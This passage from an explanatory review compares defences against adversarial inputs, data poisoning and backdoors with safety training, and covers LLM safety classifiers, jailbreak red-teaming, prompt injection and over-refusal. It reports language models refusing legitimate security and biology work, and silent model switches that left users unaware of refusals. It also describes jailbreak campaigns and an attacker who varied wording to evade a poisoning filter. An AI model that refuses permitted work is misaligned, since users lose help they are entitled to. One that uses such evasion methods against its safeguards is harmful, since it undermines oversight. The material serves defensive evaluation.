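Most of the 14-point loss on MP-Nav seems to come from removing the poisoned examples rather than from discarding too much good data. The model scored 88.3% on ordinary tasks when Li and colleagues removed nothing, and 85.2% when they removed as many examples as TraceGuard did but used a cruder ranking, which left the attack working. It scored 74.2% after TraceGuard and 71.2% when they used the true labels to make sure they removed the poisoned examples. Those examples may also have taught the model something useful. Each figure comes from one training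 run.

TraceGuard failed against ToxicTextCLIP. It removed 91% of the poisoned examples, yet attack success rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a follow-up test, attack success fell to 1.6% when every poisoned example was removed, so the few that remained had been enough for the attack to work. TraceGuard also missed BadCLIP++'s poison at all four poisoning rates below 5% of the dataset that Li and colleagues tried. In another attack, an attacker who knew about the filter varied the wording of the poisoned text, which cut the share of poisoned examples removed to about 13% and raised attack success from 1.6% to 16.5%.

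TraceGuard also removed 5–10% of the examples from unpoisoned datasets with a single source, and 20% from one that mixed several sources. A developer who suspects poisoning may accept that loss, but one who filters every dataset as a precaution will discard mostly good data.

### Visible patches

An attacker with a printed sticker can completely change the part of a picture it covers, but nothing else. Masking is a natural defence because covering the sticker removes the whole attack.

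PatchCleanser, a masking defence, works with an unmodified classifier. It classifies the picture under each of a set of masks, chosen so that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. If the label is the same under every mask, the system returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each masked picture whose label disagrees with the majority and adds a second mask in every position. It accepts the minority label only if that label never changes. If the classifier would label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, this second round rejects any wrong label, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. It accepts the correct label, since the first mask already covers the patch. On an ordinary picture, the method can go wrong when a mask hides the object itself.

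Smoothed-ViT instead classifies one narrow band of the picture at a time and takes a vote. A picture 224 pixels wide has 224 band positions, each with one vote. If the bands are 20 pixels wide, a patch 22 pixels wide, about 1% of the picture's area, touches at most 22 + 20 − 1 = 41 of them. The attacker can therefore switch at most 41 votes, and the winning label is safe if it leads by more than 82. With three such patches in separate columns, the attacker could switch 123 votes, so the label would need to lead by more than 246, which is impossible with 224 votes.

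*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) adds a filter before this vote. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted median of its neighbours, using windows of three sizes, and gives less weight to neighbours that are distant or very different in colour.

| Patches on ImageNet | Filtered-ViT: clean accuracy | Filtered-ViT: robust accuracy | Smoothed-ViT: clean accuracy | Smoothed-ViT: robust accuracy |
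|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 1% of the picture | 85.1% | 53.2% | 77.8% | 43.8% |
| Four, 1% each | 79.8% | 46.3% | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| One, 4% of the picture | 67.5% | 36.7% | 64.7% | 35.3% |

The filter improves both measures in every row, most of all with four small patches. But clean accuracy differs between the rows, and it shouldn't for a single fixed system, because ordinary pictures contain no patch. Khanal and colleagues may have changed the model's settings for each kind of patch, in which case an operator would have to decide in advance which patches to expect. They also give no accuracy for an undefended model, so the loss from either defence is unknown. Both systems use a specially trained classifier with the defence built in, so this compares two modified models, not screening with modification.

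A filter for patches may sometimes help ordinary users. Khanal and colleagues describe a chest X-ray on which a standard model mistook a pacemaker for a lung mass in 74% of trials, while their model did so in 36%. One image shows only that such a benefit is possible.

### Network traffic

Both approaches have striking results in intrusion detection, but there is no fair comparison between them. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tests a detector for traffic that an attacker has altered to get past a monitoring system. The detector raised 2 false alarms on 39,058 unaltered stretches of traffic and missed 111 of 39,058 altered ones. At those rates, about two thirds of its alarms would be correct even if only one stretch in 10,000 were altered. Most alarms from the image detectors in earlier sections would be false even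 if attacks were far more common. However, the detector did much worse on some kinds of traffic. On one smart light bulb, it caught only 28% of altered port scans, which look for ways into a device, and 24% of altered probes for the services running on it.

*Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that adversarial training gave 95.3% accuracy on ordinary traffic and 94.5% under a single-step attack. Single-step attacks are a weak test, since the image classifiers that resisted them did not resist other attacks. The two studies also use different traffic, attacks and measures, so the detector's very low false-alarm rate doesn't show that the detector is the better choice.

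None of these studies tested malware classifiers, speech recognition or object detection, and their results vary too much to assume that any one pattern holds for those tasks.

| Task and attack | Screening | Changing the model | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics, CONSERVAttack | Fooling ratio 0.05–0.08; rejects about 20% of clean events at strict thresholds, on another task | Fooling ratio 0.15–0.20; clean loss unknown | For protection against this attack, but not for the loss on clean events |
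| Backdoors, CIFAR-10, average of five | AIF filter: loses 5.1 points; 2.4% of attacks still work | NAD repair: loses 3.2 points; 8.4% of attacks still work | Yes, though the attacks weren't designed to beat the filter |
| Backdoors, CLIP models | BDetCLIP: loses 2.4–5.4 points; cuts attack success by 0–83 points | CleanCLIP: from a gain of 3.5 points to a loss of 12.1; cuts attack success by 0–92 points | Yes, but the better defence depends on the attack |
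| Poisoned training data, MM-Poison | TraceGuard: loses 0.49 points; cuts the attack measure by 19.81 | RoCLIP: loses 58.99 points; cuts the attack measure by 20.76 | Yes, but it screens training data, not live inputs |
| Visible patches, ImageNet | No matched result | Filtered-ViT: 85.1% clean, 53.2% robust accuracy with one 1% patch | No |
| Network intrusion | 0.005% false alarms; catches 99.7% of altered traffic | 95.3% clean accuracy; 94.5% under a single-step attack | No, the data and attacks differ |

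## Do safety filters on language models cost less than safety training?

A good safety filter now burdens a language model's users very little on an average request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested one that refuses about one request in 2,000 and probably adds about 1% to the computing needed. In the closest thing to a matched test, on everyday chemistry conversations, a filter and safety training each refused about the same share of harmless requests, but the filter stopped far more attacks. The averages understate the burden on biologists and security staff, whose harmless requests set off safeguards many times more often than other people's.

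### Counting refusals instead of wrong labels

A language model answers in free text, so most requests have no single correct answer. Researchers replace clean accuracy with two other measurements. They score the model on ordinary tasks with checkable answers, such as exam questions, and they count over-refusals, which are harmless requests that the system declines. The over-refusal rate is a false-alarm rate, counted the same way as for image detectors. Researchers measure protection as the share of jailbreaks that fail. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get help that the system is meant to refuse.

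Either the model or a filter can turn a request down, so the share of harmless requests that get an answer is

1 − (share the model declines) − (share the model would answer but a filter blocks)

Safety training fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests. It can make the model decline harmless ones too, and it may change the quality of the remaining answers. A safety filter, like a detector that screens images before they reach a classifier, leaves the model itself unchanged, so it can lower an exam score only by blocking questions.

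The over-refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless requests are tested. XSTest, a well-known set of 450 prompts, pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe requests that resemble them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks the test as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. OR-Bench is larger, with 80,000 prompts. Such tests consist of hard cases, so a system will usually refuse a larger share of them than of real traffic.

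### Reading the request, the answer or both

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An input classifier checks the request before it reaches the model, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. The output classifier can stop a harmful answer even if the request looked innocent.

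The method starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of restricted and permitted topics. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers on every topic in both lists. The researchers then paraphrase and translate these examples, disguise some of them using known attack techniques, and fine-tune language models on the results to tell restricted content from permitted content.

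After each token (a word or part of one), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible while limiting false alarms, for example to at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on a set of real multi-turn conversations.

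The list of permitted topics is meant to reduce false alarms, but it also improved protection. Without the examples generated from it, the classifiers were much worse at telling dangerous chemistry from ordinary chemistry. They then needed looser thresholds to keep false alarms within the limits, so more attacks got through.

### How the refusal rate fell from 44% to 0.05%

The first version, a prototype, refused far too much, and would have turned away about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack it, and about 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single strategy that got reasonably detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

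Sharma and colleagues then expanded the permitted list, enlarged the training data and reset the thresholds. With these changes, a version covering the same range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. A version covering only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and needed 23.7% more computing than the model alone. That increase in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.55 points.

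The 0.38-point figure and the thousands of hours of attacks therefore come from different systems. Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons version only with automated attacks. That version blocked more than 95% of the attacks that were not used in its training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. However, a fixed set of attacks is a weaker test than attacks by people who adapt to the defence.

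In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. This helps catch answers that look harmless on their own but harmful alongside the request. The exchange classifier was harder to evade but needed 50% more computing than the separate classifiers, so they put a check that needs less computing in front of it.

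The cheap check in the final system is a linear probe, which uses numbers that the protected model computes anyway. If *h* is the list of internal activations at the current token, the probe calculates

probability of harm = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The system averages the probe's scores over recent tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a probe on a medium-sized open model takes about 377,000 operations per token, whereas running even a small separate language model takes about 8 billion.

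When the probe's score is high, as it is for about 5.5% of traffic, the system runs a full classifier and combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. It refuses a request only if the combined score is high, so the probe can flag far more requests than a standalone filter could.

| System tested in 2026 | Production requests refused | Serious failures found | Computing, relative to the older pair |
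|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 150% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% |

A serious failure is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The refusal rate in the last row comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the older pair still needed about 23.7% more computing than the model alone, as it did in 2025, then 3.5% of that is an overhead of about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because both the classifiers and the protected model had changed.

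Cunningham and colleagues report a 0.05% refusal rate for their new design, compared with 0.38% in 2025. Most of that drop seems to have come from thresholds, training data or a different mix of traffic, because their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The new design's clearest gain is in compute efficiency.

The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weaker than it looks in the table. If the system were exactly as easy to beat as the older pair, we would expect about 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

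### One million requests, 100 attacks

As with image detectors, most alarms are false when attacks are rare, even at a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose a service receives one million requests, 100 of which are attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.38%, the filter refuses about 3,800 harmless requests (0.0038 × 999,900). If it also stops 95 of the attacks, only about one refusal in 41 is correct.

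| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (2025 prototype) | about 440,000 | 0.02% |
| 1.74% (2025, all weapon types) | about 17,400 | 0.5% |
| 0.38% (2025, chemical weapons) | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% (2026) | about 500 | 16% |

The table assumes that every version stops 95 of the 100 attacks and all the refusals measured on real traffic were false alarms. Some were presumably correct, so the actual false-alarm rates are a little lower.

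Whether 3,800 refusals are too many depends on what the filter prevents. Safety training alone stopped 14% of attacks in the 2025 test, so the classifiers stop about 81 more of the 100 attacks, and they refuse about 47 harmless requests for each extra attack stopped. At the 2026 rate, they would refuse about six. Refusing 47 harmless requests is easy to justify if it prevents one person from getting serious help with a chemical weapon, but it would be hard to justify if the filter only blocked rude jokes.

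An attacker can also try again, so stopping 95% of attempts can stop fewer than 95% of attackers. This is why Anthropic's tests count both single successes and strategies that work on many questions.

### Safety training and filters on the same model

Sharma and colleagues' chemistry test is the best available comparison because it counts refusals from both safety training and classifiers on one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of 1,000 real conversations about chemistry, the safety-trained model itself declined 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%.

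| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chemistry conversations refused | Automated attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training alone | 3.6% | 14% |
| Safety training and classifiers | 7.0% | more than 95% |

With 1,000 conversations, the refusal rate from each source is uncertain by about 1 percentage point, so the difference between the two is within the margin of error. The classifiers stopped about six times as many attacks for a similar number of refusals.

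The comparison is somewhat unfair to safety training, which covers every kind of harm, so some of the model's refusals may have had nothing to do with weapons, and a few may have been correct. The attacks were also jailbreaks, many built from methods already known to work on safety-trained models. Safety training would do much better on a test that used direct requests for something dangerous.

In a second test with a similar result, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts that people had written to attack the prototype. About 16% succeeded against a model without safety training, 14% against a safety-trained one, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. But these were the prototype's classifiers, which refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Even fewer of the same prompts succeeded against the improved version, which refused 1.74% of ordinary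 traffic, although nobody had written attacks specifically against it.

Neither test shows how much safety training lowers scores on ordinary tasks. Measuring that would require comparing a model with the same model before safety training, and companies usually release only the trained one. Sharma and colleagues used an Anthropic model from before safety training to measure attack success, but not to compare exam scores. *OR-Bench* tested 32 models from eight families and found that those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests. The models differ in many other ways, so this correlation can't show how much of the refusing is due to training.

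A side experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests why safety training causes over-refusal. They trained the same classifier from several starting points and got better results from a model without safety training than from one with it. They attribute this to safety training teaching models broad ideas of what is harmful. For instance, a model may learn to treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous, and then have trouble learning the narrower rule the classifier needs.

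Developers can also train a model on successful attacks, the closest equivalent of adversarial training for images. In Sharma and colleagues' early experiments, the effect of this training didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. Circuit breakers train the model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce a harmful answer. Latent adversarial training teaches it to behave well despite disturbances to its internal activations. Sharma and colleagues consider it unclear whether these methods alone could match classifiers against universal jailbreaks.

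Language models that work as agents, reading web pages, files and email for a user, face a related problem called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in that material to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for. A developer can screen the material with a detector or train the model to ignore instructions in it. The fairest measure of how much either defence reduces the agent's usefulness is the share of harmless tasks it still completes. A detector may remove a document required for the task, while a trained model may ignore instructions that the user wanted it to follow, such as the steps in an installation guide.

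A filter is also more likely to raise a false alarm when an agent reads more. Chat users would hardly notice a filter that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless items. But if those errors are independent, an agent that reads 200 harmless items during a long task has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, which could interrupt the task.

### Refusals by the service and by the model

A user often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a filter around it. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *RefusalBench*, using 141 protein-design prompts. The prompts come in groups of three that request the same task for different targets: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or one that US rules or databases list as a toxin or a serious biological threat. The researchers sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models.

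Anthropic's models were much more likely to refuse than the others, and Weidener and colleagues attribute this mainly to the service rather than the models' weights. The judges gave "safety policy" as the reason for 99.8% of these refusals, but the researchers' rules assigned that reason automatically to some answers that a service had filtered, which weakens this evidence. A better clue is that changing the general instructions given to the models moved Anthropic's refusal rates by at most 6.7 points, but those of three other companies' models by 27 to 87 points. A separate filter would be less sensitive to such instructions than a model's own judgement.

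The prompts also show that a high refusal rate doesn't mean good judgement. Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* leaderboard lists nine models that reliably refuse openly dangerous requests. Their refusal rates on the harmless prompts range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Both models refused all 75 attempts in the test of openly dangerous requests, so Kimi was no safer on that test despite refusing far more harmless prompts.

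Weidener and colleagues score each model by its refusal rate on the riskiest third of the prompts minus its refusal rate on the harmless third. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching risky prompts, so it had probably begun to refuse more harmless ones. The score is flawed because even the riskiest prompts in the main test describe legitimate research, so a model can score higher by refusing scientists who have good reasons to ask.

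For the safety index introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026), Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, with any filters in place. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. A refusal by an open-weight model must therefore come from the model itself, while a refusal by a proprietary one may come from the model or a filter.

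This reflects what a determined attacker would face, since anyone who downloads a model can leave out the filter. But a difference in score between an open and a proprietary model then doesn't show which was better trained. The index rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusing. It leaves out topics where the right answer is a matter of judgement. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a system treats a virologist, whose requests often involve those topics.

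### Security staff and biologists

As with pictures from poor cameras, a low average can hide a high rate for a small group. If all of a filter's false alarms fall on one type of request, then

false-alarm rate in the group = overall rate / the group's share of requests

If the overall refusal rate is 0.05% and all the refusals fall on one group, that group would have 5% of its requests refused if it sends 1% of all requests, and 25% if it sends 0.2%.

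False alarms rose steeply with the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers, which blocked 0.38% of general conversations but 3.4% of chemistry conversations. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If false alarms were independent of the model's mistakes, they would lower a 74% score on those GPQA questions to about 55%. Larger classifiers made fewer such errors at the same level of protection, so the errors arise partly because small classifiers aren't capable enough at advanced chemistry.

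Security work has the same difficulty, because defenders and attackers discuss the same things. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three language models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals.

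| Requests from defenders | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weaknesses) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| All requests | 12.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of legitimate security requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, refused 6.6%. Llama's refusals probably came from its training, since a downloaded model has no filter unless the operator adds one. If so, safety training alone led Llama to refuse about one in 15 of these requests.

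The models seem to have reacted to how close a request was to dangerous subjects rather than to what the person wanted. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Defenders who explained that they had permission were refused more often than those who didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). Only about one request in 17 mentioned permission, and those requests may have been more sensitive. But when Campbell and colleagues removed the explanation and left the task the same, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the explanation itself seems to have made refusal more likely.

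Refusals do more harm when software sends the requests. A person can rephrase a question or look elsewhere, but Weidener and colleagues point out that one refusal can end an automated research job. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a wrongful refusal, and any refusal ends the job, a ten-step job finishes about 60% of the time.

### Falling back to an older model

Anthropic has made each false alarm on Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable public models, less disruptive by sending most flagged requests to an older model. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the substitute is Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. This resembles routing suspicious pictures to a robust classifier, except that the older model is safer mainly because it is less capable of giving dangerous help. Anthropic explains that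 Opus 5 doesn't switch to another model for biology questions because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research work that could lead to serious harm.

As with routed pictures, a user who triggers a false alarm loses only the difference in quality between the two answers. That difference may be nothing for a question about an ordinary blood test, but it may be most of the value for a hard research problem, which is presumably why the user chose the stronger model.

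One false alarm can also affect more than one answer. After a switch, the conversation stays with the older model until the user changes back, and the original message may then trigger another switch. The checks cover files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything unusual. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal instead of a switch unless they have set up a fallback.

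On its help page, Anthropic warns people doing even routine security work to expect "high fallback rates", and it doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development. It gives no percentages, but security users probably have a higher false-alarm rate than biology users. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer, but only in the categories with the fewest false alarms, which include biology but not cybersecurity.

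Users can report false alarms only if they know about them. At first, Fable 5 switched models without telling the user when someone asked for help with building advanced AI models. AI researchers objected, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would make these switches visible. A false alarm looks like a poor answer from the better model to a user who can't see the switch, and a count of refusals would not include it.

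Anthropic chose this caution deliberately, conceding in its launch announcement that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes flag harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, and that far fewer occurred on everyday health and education questions. If 20% of a group's biology questions had triggered a fallback before the update, about 3% would afterwards, assuming the group saw the average improvement.

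The strict version protected well. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). But FAR.AI published that result nine days before Anthropic announced the biology update, so it can't show whether the version with fewer false alarms is equally hard to break.
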